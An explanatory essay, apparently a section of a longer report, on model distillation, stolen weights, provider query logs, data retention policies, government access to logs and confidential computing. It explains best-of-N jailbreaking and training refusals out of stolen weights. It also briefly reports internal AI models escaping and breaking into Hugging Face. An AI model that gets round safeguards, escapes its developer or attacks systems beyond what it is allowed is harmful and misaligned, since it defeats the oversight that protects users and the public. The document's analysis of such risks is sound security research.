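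A distilled model keeps some of the skills that the distiller asked about. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The match may be only apparent, because a model can equal another on the tasks it practised and fall well short elsewhere. Still, the match can be close on important tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 when Anthropic tested it on Amazon's material, though nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation.

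A distilled imitation doesn't contain the original's weights, and the distiller can't work them out from the answers. Each answer shows how the model responded to one prompt, whereas the weights determine how it would respond to any prompt. The distiller also gets only the answers the provider lets through. If a classifier blocks working exploits, the training data will contain few of them, although a model that learns to program well may still pick up some ability to write them. Someone who steals the weights gets the blocked abilities too, and doesn't need to have a good model already or pay for more training.

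Safeguards are a partial exception, because a distilled model may suit a criminal better than the original. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to collect refusals, though it can still train its model to refuse requests afterwards. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the model without stealing or distilling anything.

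Distillation is also much less risky than theft. Osmonbekov (2026) described it as a cheaper way to catch up than stealing servers or smuggling chips, and noted that current export controls don't cover it. Anthropic argues that chip controls still help because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That may be true, but Anthropic has long supported those controls and would rather people didn't conclude that its Chinese competitors had caught up by themselves.

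A distilled model goes out of date, which leads the distiller to query newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the weights of an earlier model would have had to break in again to get the new one.

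## What query logs reveal about a user's intentions

Anthropic could tell that MiniMax had switched models within 24 hours because the requests went through Anthropic's own servers. A query log can also help a provider work out who a user is and what they are trying to do. The user's requests reveal some of this, but the information they give the model to get a good answer often reveals more.

A user might paste an office memo into a model and ask it to fix the grammar. The request itself is harmless, and the model will probably comply. But the provider then has the memo, which may reveal who the writer's boss is, whom the office is watching and what it plans to do next month.

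Some tasks can't be done without giving the model revealing material. A user can ask how elections work in Bolivia without saying why, but has to submit a document to have it edited, translated or summarised. The user can replace names with placeholders and restore them afterwards, but this takes effort, and the rest of the text may still show what kind of organisation wrote it.

### From a log to a purpose

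An investigator can start with the connection data, which include the time of each request and the internet address it came from. The address suggests the user's location. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the address by routing traffic through a server elsewhere, but it doesn't hide the time, and a few weeks of requests will show roughly when the user's working day starts and ends.

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts that used VPNs but were active mostly during business hours in mainland China. The hours don't settle the users' location, since Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia keep the same time as Beijing. The users also drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting, but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used on the mainland, whereas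 Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. Singapore also uses simplified characters, so the two clues together still leave some doubt.

The terms in a user's queries can suggest who employs them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users who asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitioning, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai. Few people outside China's public security system would need all of those, though a police contractor might. OpenAI said it couldn't establish exactly which institution the users belonged to.

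The material users upload or paste in reveals more specific details. Someone using a Nimbus Hub account uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and asked for an email tailored to that person's background, which gave OpenAI the name of a target. Another user, probably in Russia, was writing articles about African politics and pasted in edits and feedback that they attributed to their manager.

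Finally, the investigator can read the requests in order. The Nimbus Hub accounts asked where US federal offices were, which states had the most federal staff and which online forums American finance professionals used. They asked for emails offering state officials and policy analysts well-paid but vaguely described consulting work, which would begin with a video call. One account also asked how to install software that swaps faces on live video. An ordinary recruiter or a curious person might make any one of these requests, but together they look like a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit sources. OpenAI called this only a possible intention, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

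OpenAI was right to be cautious, because when guilty users are rare, even a pattern strongly associated with guilt mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is recruiting spies, and that a pattern like this appears in the logs of 90% of recruiters and 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag nine recruiters and about a thousand other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be recruiters. The pattern is a reason to look more closely, but the provider needs more specific evidence before it can say what a user intends.

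Matching query logs with outside records can sometimes reveal a user's intentions. OpenAI (2025) described a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Users sometimes also reveal their intentions directly. A few workers in a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

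### The "cyber special operations" account

The most revealing published case also comes from OpenAI's February report. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi. She was about to become Japan's prime minister and had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

The user already had a six-part plan. It would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and send complaints about her immigration policies to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. It would also use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China. Finally, it would spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to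 advise on any of this, and the user stopped sending prompts for a while.

At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. It described a campaign against Takaichi that followed the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia. The user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, and that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

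The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, and would have done so even if OpenAI had never looked at the account. It didn't stop the campaign, because the operators had other models and presumably could have managed without any. The log prevented nothing in October, but it gave OpenAI the plan, an account of how the plan had gone, and hashtags that its investigators could look up on other companies' sites.

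A provider that cuts a user off quickly can also learn less about what the user intends. If OpenAI had closed the account after the refusal, it might never have received the status report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said when it first noticed the user, but it was checking the claims against social media by late November and eventually banned the account.

Most of the user's activity consisted of more reports like this one. Lyngaas wrote in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official used ChatGPT "like a diary". The user called the work "cyber special operations", and said that 300 people in their province did it and that other provinces had similar teams. The user described thousands of fake accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 different tactics. Some tactics were crude, such as flooding critics'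 conversations with irrelevant posts. In a bolder case, the user said, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The teams had also experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines.

CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that all this came from a single account. The operation had models that no foreign company could monitor, but one person exposed it by using ChatGPT to get better-written reports. A private model protects an organisation's secrets only if staff use it instead of an outside service.

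### How much of the story holds up

OpenAI checked the user's claims against public websites and news reports, with mixed results.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found elsewhere | What it couldn't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi used its own hashtags | One of the hashtags on X, Blogspot, YouTube and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October | That operators approached influencers |
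| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 news report of fake obituaries and gravestone pictures, and an X account that posted one | Who was behind them |
| A website published personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site whose logo carried the exact name the user gave | How it affected the dissidents |
| Operators impersonated the dissident Hui Bo and filed thousands of complaints against him | Lookalike accounts on X and Bluesky, and a restriction on his real X account | Whether anyone sent the complaints, or whether they led to the restriction |
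| 300 people worked on this in one province | No direct evidence | The number |
| The teams used DeepSeek and Qwen | Earlier cases of users in China turning to open-weight models for similar work | Whether these teams did |

The best evidence is the hashtag, a rare and slightly unnatural Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". Many of the accounts posting it dated from late October, when the user was reporting on the launch. In November, accounts with the same memes began using a more idiomatic version. One X account also links the campaign to other operations the user described. It posted the original hashtag on 19 November, and its only earlier activity was nine replies in January attacking two targets of those operations, the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

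The older matches are weaker evidence because a news outlet had reported the fake obituaries in 2023 and OpenAI had exposed the website in 2024. Someone could have written about either without taking part.

Almost all the evidence for the operation's size comes from the user's own account, and people who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. But some of the figures are unflattering. In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Someone inventing an operation to impress a superior would probably have claimed more engagement. The low figures also fit what OpenAI found. The most popular anti-Takaichi meme it found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four.

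### Work reports

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of banned accounts, both probably in China. The first probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. This group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills, and fake accounts posing as Americans then posted them on X.

OpenAI knows what precautions this team took because the team asked ChatGPT to write and edit work reports describing them. The reports covered how to build believable personas from everyday content, keep backup accounts and separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were coordinated. The team thought hard about what the platforms carrying its posts could see but, apart from using VPNs, seems to have thought much less about what OpenAI could see.

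The second group made political cartoons about American tariffs. In its prompts, the group specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China and Xi Jinping. Anyone with the log can see that the operators left them out deliberately, which the finished cartoons alone don't show. One user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments.

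OpenAI remarked on the irony of using American AI to criticise American AI, and said it couldn't tell why the operators hadn't used a Chinese model. They may have wanted better English or been used to ChatGPT. Either way, users who have a more private alternative don't always use it.

In other cases, too, the revealing queries were for office paperwork. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews about their work. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that had secretly set up a research centre in Latin America. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind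 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A filter for propaganda alone would have missed much of that operation. The centre's local staff seem not to have known whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, noted that much of what the centre published appeared to be the staff's own research, so OpenAI learned more from the operators' paperwork than most readers could have from the centre's website.

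### Outside checks

No independent researcher appears to have tested OpenAI's attributions against the logs themselves. Social media companies used to allow something close to this by giving researchers data from networks the companies had taken down, as DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. The companies could see internet addresses, logins and devices, while the researchers could follow an operation across several sites. The researchers' evidence did not always support the company's account.

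In 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that it had connected to China or Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets about the American midterm elections, and the observatory's researchers found that 84% of those got no likes. DiResta says political pressure later shut the observatory down. Similar research on chatbots would be harder in any case, because the tweets were already public and people's prompts are not.

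Outsiders can still study what an operation posts. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), from a Washington research institute, identified more than 330 fake accounts, including a cluster that attacked Takaichi around Japan's February election. The institute attributed the network to China partly because the accounts were busiest during Chinese business hours and X's location data placed several in Hong Kong. The Chinese embassy called the analysis "groundless", according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. The accounts make OpenAI's story more plausible but don't confirm it, because they were active months after the October campaign.

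The same goes for a study by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and the company Sakana AI, summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*. They analysed 400,000 posts critical of Japan and found that a large campaign, probably by the Chinese government, began in mid-November, after Takaichi had spoken about defending Taiwan. The October campaign was evidently much smaller. Li's team said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the findings confirmed what dissidents had experienced for years. Dissidents know about the harassment at first hand because they are its targets, but they don't necessarily know who organised it.

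The data centre case has had a little more checking. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that when OpenAI published it, Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR "We haven't found much". *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that X announced in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. DiResta thinks some of these accounts belonged to the network OpenAI had described. Linvill reconstructed part of the activity and found it had essentially no audience.

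A second company has partly backed up the first, but both have an interest in the subject. OpenAI needs data centres, and so do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk. Both companies would benefit if people thought opposition to data centres came from Beijing. To its credit, OpenAI said plainly that the debate already existed and that it saw no sign of the operation succeeding.

The strongest outside support is for a different network, a Chinese operation on X. OpenAI acknowledged that Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, had independently discovered part of it. The operation was still running after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

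### Careful users

A provider's threat reports cover only the users it caught and chose to write about. Careless users are easier to catch, so they will be heavily overrepresented. Suppose a tenth of the people running covert operations through an API are careless, and the provider catches half of those but only 1% of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 operators, it would catch 50 careless and nine careful ones. About 85% of its cases would involve careless operators, and a reader might conclude that covert operators routinely paste their secrets into chatbots, even though nine in ten don't.

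Published cases show that query logs can reveal a great deal about some users' intentions, including those of state employees who should have been more careful. The cases don't show how much logs reveal about a typical intelligence officer, and a provider can't count the operations it missed, so nobody knows how often logs reveal a user's intentions.

A careful user can work at odd hours, write in English, leave out names, or invent an innocent reason for each request. They can also split a plan between accounts, or between companies so that no single provider sees the whole sequence. OpenAI may have seen one half of such a split, though the user probably did it for convenience rather than secrecy. The user writing about African politics asked ChatGPT to draft image prompts for Google's Gemini, so the record of that work was spread across two companies.

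These precautions reduce the loss a user can expect from what API logs may reveal about them, their targets or their plans. But they tend to make the model less useful. The model gives more generic advice when a request leaves out its purpose, and somebody has to put the separate answers back together. This is a minor nuisance for a few factual questions but a much bigger problem for an AI agent that works on a task for hours, because the agent usually needs the goal, the files and the results of its earlier steps together. A user who can't risk showing those to a provider has to give up the agent or run one privately.

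## Who holds query logs, who can obtain them and how they can be limited

Users who have to send revealing material to a model can still try to limit who keeps it and for how long. Banks, law firms and hospitals have tried hardest, because they handle other people's secrets. Their bargaining with AI companies in 2026 changed where some of the most sensitive logs are stored.

### What providers keep

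By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, answers and material derived from them, such as a classifier's output for a request. Google's published retention period for its Gemini API was 55 days in 2025. On ChatGPT's business plans, users or their employer decide how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days unless it is legally required to keep them.

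Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing. OpenAI has to approve each customer for ZDR, and Anthropic's sales team arranges it one organisation at a time, so someone who opens an account under a false name is unlikely to get it.

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement still lets the provider keep some data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that can't work without storage. For example, a batch of requests stays on file for 29 days, and an uploaded file may stay until the customer deletes it. ZDR customers can usually use these features, but the agreement doesn't cover the data they store. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under ZDR. The agreement covers only prompts and answers, so the provider still knows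 who the customer is and how much to charge.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that the rule overrode their existing zero-data-retention agreements and that they couldn't opt out. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

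Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 succeeds. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot link the 300 attempts. Espionage and extortion campaigns pose the same problem on a larger scale because they can involve many sessions and accounts.

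The argument is sound, but a 30-day retention window also has limits. If someone sends the two halves of a plan five weeks apart, the log never holds both at once unless a classifier flags the first half and Anthropic keeps it.

Anthropic promised that only a small group of approved reviewers could read the retained conversations, and that a tamper-proof log would record each time they did. In June, it named two grounds for a review, a flag for potential serious harm and a customer's written request, and promised that reviewers' tools would prevent copying and downloading. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag as only one example of when a review can happen and omits the promise about copying. The published commitment is now looser, though practice may not have changed.

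Customers objected almost immediately. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the move would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

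Some of the objections were about paperwork, since a bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Others were about who would read the data. Rules on privileged legal material or drug-safety reports tightly restrict who may read them, and even a careful Anthropic reviewer isn't permitted to.

Forrester raised a different worry, suggesting that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. The match is poor evidence of a connection, because that order dealt with models and not with customers' prompts. But Forrester was right that a government can ask for logs once they are stored.

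### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 19 August, OpenAI published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its own alternative in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the query log and Anthropic analyses it. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. A report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio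 station, said that customers would still have to keep the data for 30 days.

The system is now available on some platforms. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the release as a public beta covering Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow. Where Amazon or Google manages the service, that company also runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its cloud.

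While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ordinary ZDR. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted in September that the June rule still applied to customers outside the enterprise scheme, and Anthropic's current documentation extends the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's design differs in who learns of a problem. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI also gets a limited signal of the activity's type and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the prompts unless the customer shares them. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but there appears to be no public report that it has done either.

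| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts and answers | For how long | Who gets the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 bought directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | A rolling window, reportedly 30 days | The customer |
| Older Claude models with ZDR | Nobody, unless Anthropic's systems flag the content | Up to two years if flagged | Anthropic |
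| OpenAI's API by default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in testing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Not announced | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline |

Anthropic's arrangement should work well against someone who steals a bank's credentials, or an employee who misuses the bank's account, because the bank wants to catch both. It would work badly if the people receiving the alerts were the culprits. Pogorelec reports that the alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers and that nobody at Anthropic can review the conversations. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on choosing trustworthy customers. OpenAI's signal would give OpenAI some protection against a dishonest customer.

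It's also unclear how Anthropic's new promise fits with its older right to keep flagged conversations for two years. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to check exactly what "zero retention" covers, including whether it covers metadata and safety signals, and a customer with serious secrets would want the answer in a contract.

### How a log reaches the US government

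The simplest route is for the provider to hand over information voluntarily. Anthropic has promised to share its threat reports with its US government partners before publishing them. These reports describe the company's conclusions about an operation, so sharing them is very different from giving officials the whole log. US law generally bars companies that carry or store communications from voluntarily disclosing the contents to the government, except in some cases, such as emergencies that threaten someone's life.

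Providers have a lot of discretion over whether to tell the police about a user's conversations. OpenAI banned a Canadian user in 2025 over conversations about violence but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for reporting. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

The government can also compel disclosure, mainly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which has no expiry date. In practice, investigators get a warrant for the contents of messages, while a subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name and payment method. Congress wrote the law for telephone and early computer services, and how its categories apply to chatbots isn't fully settled. Even so, providers normally comply with a valid warrant.

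What investigators can obtain depends on when they ask as well as on the warrant. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days and investigators arrive on day 90, they will find only the last 30 days of prompts and anything older that the provider had a reason to keep. Investigators can order the provider to preserve what it has for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and can renew the order once.

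Investigators have used this power. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a warrant in which Homeland Security agents sought OpenAI's data on a ChatGPT user they suspected of running child abuse websites. The suspect had described some harmless prompts to an undercover agent, and the agents wanted to know whose account they came from. They apparently identified him by other means, so the case does not show that OpenAI's data was decisive.

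Private litigants can also obtain logs. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This gives users some protection, but the content of a conversation can still identify its author. The preservation order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

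The law most relevant to a foreign spy is probably Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the US government require American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general categories and procedures, usually once a year, but not the individual targets. The government reported 268,590 targets in 2023. Companies can't tell targets about the collection.

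In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and widened the range of companies it covers, so the law has needed further extensions to stay in force since April 2026. A lapse wouldn't end collection immediately, because a transition rule keeps the court's existing approvals in effect until they expire. The law plausibly covers an AI provider that stores foreigners' conversations, though no public ruling appears to have settled this.

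There is no public evidence that an AI company has received a Section 702 order, but the orders are secret, so this is only weak evidence that none has. Yahoo fought a similar order in 2007 and 2008, lost, and was threatened with a fine of $250,000 a day. The public didn't see most of the documents from the case until 2014. A foreign intelligence officer deciding whether to use Claude would be unwise to assume that no such order exists.

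Enterprise Frontier Safeguards change where investigators have to go for query logs. If the log is in a bank's cloud account, a warrant served on Anthropic won't produce it, because Anthropic doesn't have it. Investigators can instead try the bank or the cloud company, though the cloud company may hold only encrypted data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must produce data it controls even if the servers are abroad, so choosing a data centre in Frankfurt doesn't by itself protect a customer. Who controls the encryption keys matters more than where the data is stored. Anthropic also offers customer-managed keys outside the new scheme, and the customer's cloud provider records each time Anthropic uses one in an audit log that the customer can check.

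### The same question in China

Americans and Europeans who use a Chinese AI service risk exposing their queries to the Chinese state. DeepSeek, for example, has told users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China, where the state can demand it directly from the company.

Critics usually point to Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In a common English translation, it requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and another article requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. The law provides for up to 15 days' detention for obstructing their work but sets no penalty for declining to help.

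Lawyers disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law compels companies to do. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in a 2018 opinion that Huawei submitted to American regulators, argued that the law didn't oblige the company to plant spying tools in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion largely missed the point, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist the state in court. Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, thinks foreigners often read too much into Article 7 of the law, but agrees that whether the state gets its way doesn't depend on the article's wording.

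I find Clarke's and Daum's point about power more persuasive than either side's close reading of Article 7. In any case, another Chinese law, the Data Security Law of 2021, explicitly requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation, after what the law calls strict approval procedures. China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, but this doesn't rule out requests that Chinese law allows.

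The evidence that China's government has obtained query logs is much weaker than the evidence that it has the legal power to do so. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had shared user information with Beijing, but gave no documents to support this. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without their consent. That finding shows careless or improper sharing with another business, but doesn't show that an intelligence agency read the prompts.

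A German using Claude and an American using DeepSeek are in fairly similar positions, since each gives prompts to a company that a foreign government can secretly compel to help it. In the American system, though, judges sometimes rule against the government, and companies can fight an order without fear of being shut down. Those protections are valuable to ordinary users but do little for a spy, whom Section 702 is designed to target.

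### Hiding the prompt from the provider

A user who trusts neither the provider nor its government can look for a technical way to keep the prompt hidden. Ordinary encryption protects it only on the way to the server. The server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it, so anyone who controls the server could copy it.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that keeps data sealed while it is processed. The user's device first asks the server for an attestation, a statement signed by the processor that identifies the software it has loaded. The device checks that this software matches a version outsiders have inspected, then encrypts the prompt with a key that only the sealed part of that machine can use. The model runs inside the sealed part, and the answer comes back encrypted. If everything works, the company's engineers see only encrypted data.

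Several services offer this. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Meta uses a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute for some of its Gemini features in November 2025. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sell access to open-weight models running in sealed hardware. Microsoft rents out cloud machines that let customers do this themselves. But the main Claude and GPT APIs don't appear to offer customers the same kind of proof, so anyone who wants the strongest models generally has to rely on the provider's promises.

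Confidential computing has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, fitted between a server's processor and its memory, to extract secrets from sealed environments built on Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the company that owns the data centre or a government that can compel it. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee, but less well against an intelligence agency that has the operator's help.

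Mathematical methods could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but it is still far too slow for a frontier model.

Even when the text of a query is perfectly sealed, the provider or its network can usually still see the account, the payment, the time of each request and roughly how long the prompt and answer were. Apple sends requests through an outside relay to hide the user's internet address. Some chat services forward requests to the model for the same purpose, but the user then has to trust the service. In 2025, Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack called Whisper Leak, in which the size and timing of encrypted data packets in a streamed answer often revealed whether a conversation was about a topic they had chosen in advance.

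A provider can also put its classifier inside the sealed environment, where it reads the prompt and sends out only a warning, much like OpenAI's limited signal. The provider then learns of a problem without seeing the details and can close the account.

The provider can ban an account or withdraw a model without reading any prompts, so it doesn't need that warning to cut someone off. Perfectly hiding their prompts would not have helped Fable 5 customers during the June 2026 suspension.

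## What a stolen copy adds, and how it can be discovered

Someone with a stolen copy of Fable 5 would have had both privacy and a working model during the suspension. A thief can lose one of these advantages without losing the other.

A stolen copy is irrevocable because the developer can't switch it off. It is covert only while the developer doesn't know that anyone has it. An API account under a false name can also be covert, sometimes for months, but the provider can close the account as soon as it notices.

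| | Can the developer end the use? | Does the developer know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| API account under a false name | Yes, once it notices | Not at first |
| Stolen copy, theft undiscovered | No | No |
| Stolen copy, theft discovered | No | It knows that the weights are gone, but perhaps not who has them or what for |
| Open-weight model | No | It knows that anyone may have the model, but not who is doing what with it |

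A developer can't revoke access to stolen weights, but police or soldiers might seize the machines running them. Because the weights take up only a few terabytes and fit on a hard drive, ending their use for good means finding every copy.

### What the holder gains and lacks

The holder of a stolen copy can train away the model's refusals, use it without a provider logging the queries, and run it as fast as the holder's own machines allow. Because no provider records the queries, the holder can give the model a whole case file, including names, which a careful API customer wouldn't do.

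Because no update will change the model, an organisation can spend months learning where the model makes mistakes on a particular kind of work, and build software around it. The organisation can also train the model further on material it would never upload to an American company, such as intercepted messages in a specific dialect, and give the result to whomever it likes.

The holder of a stolen copy gets no updates. They have to find the computing power and replace whatever the provider built around the model, such as search, a safe place to run code, and the software that lets the model work as an agent. They also can't learn how to make the next model from the weights alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but most of that knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads. That knowledge is valuable because better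 algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### How the secret can get out

The theft itself may leave traces. A developer might notice an unusual data transfer at the time, or find it in old network records while investigating something else. But evidence of a break-in often shows only that someone got in, and the developer then has to guess whether they took the weights.

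The people who use the copy can also expose it, because they either know where it came from or may start to wonder why its answers are so good. An agency can restrict it to a few trusted staff, but then fewer people benefit from it. Sharing the copy with an ally raises the risk of discovery. If a holder has a 5% risk of discovery each month, the chance of keeping the secret for a year is 54% (0.95^12). If the holder gives a copy to an ally who runs the same risk independently, the chance that both stay hidden for the year falls to 29%.

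Investigators may also find the machines. This is a serious risk for a gang renting cloud servers in a country with a competent police force. The risk is much smaller for a state using its own data centre, though a rival's hackers might still get in. Once someone has the file, identifying it is fairly easy. An unaltered copy matches the original exactly. For altered copies, *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) proposes comparing mathematical properties of one group of weights. In the paper's tests, these properties survived further training, pruning (removing parts of the model) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

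What a thief makes with stolen material can also reveal the theft. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on AI security, gives the example of the American F-35 fighter. China stole many of the plans, partly by attacking less secure contractors, and built an aircraft that looks strikingly similar. A model that translates documents for an intelligence agency may never produce anything an outsider sees, unlike a fighter, which has to fly where people can photograph it.

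An unusually capable attack may also raise suspicion that a model has been stolen. In July, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but not whose it was. Days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the attacker had been a stolen copy running on private machines, every provider could have searched its logs and found no record of the attack.

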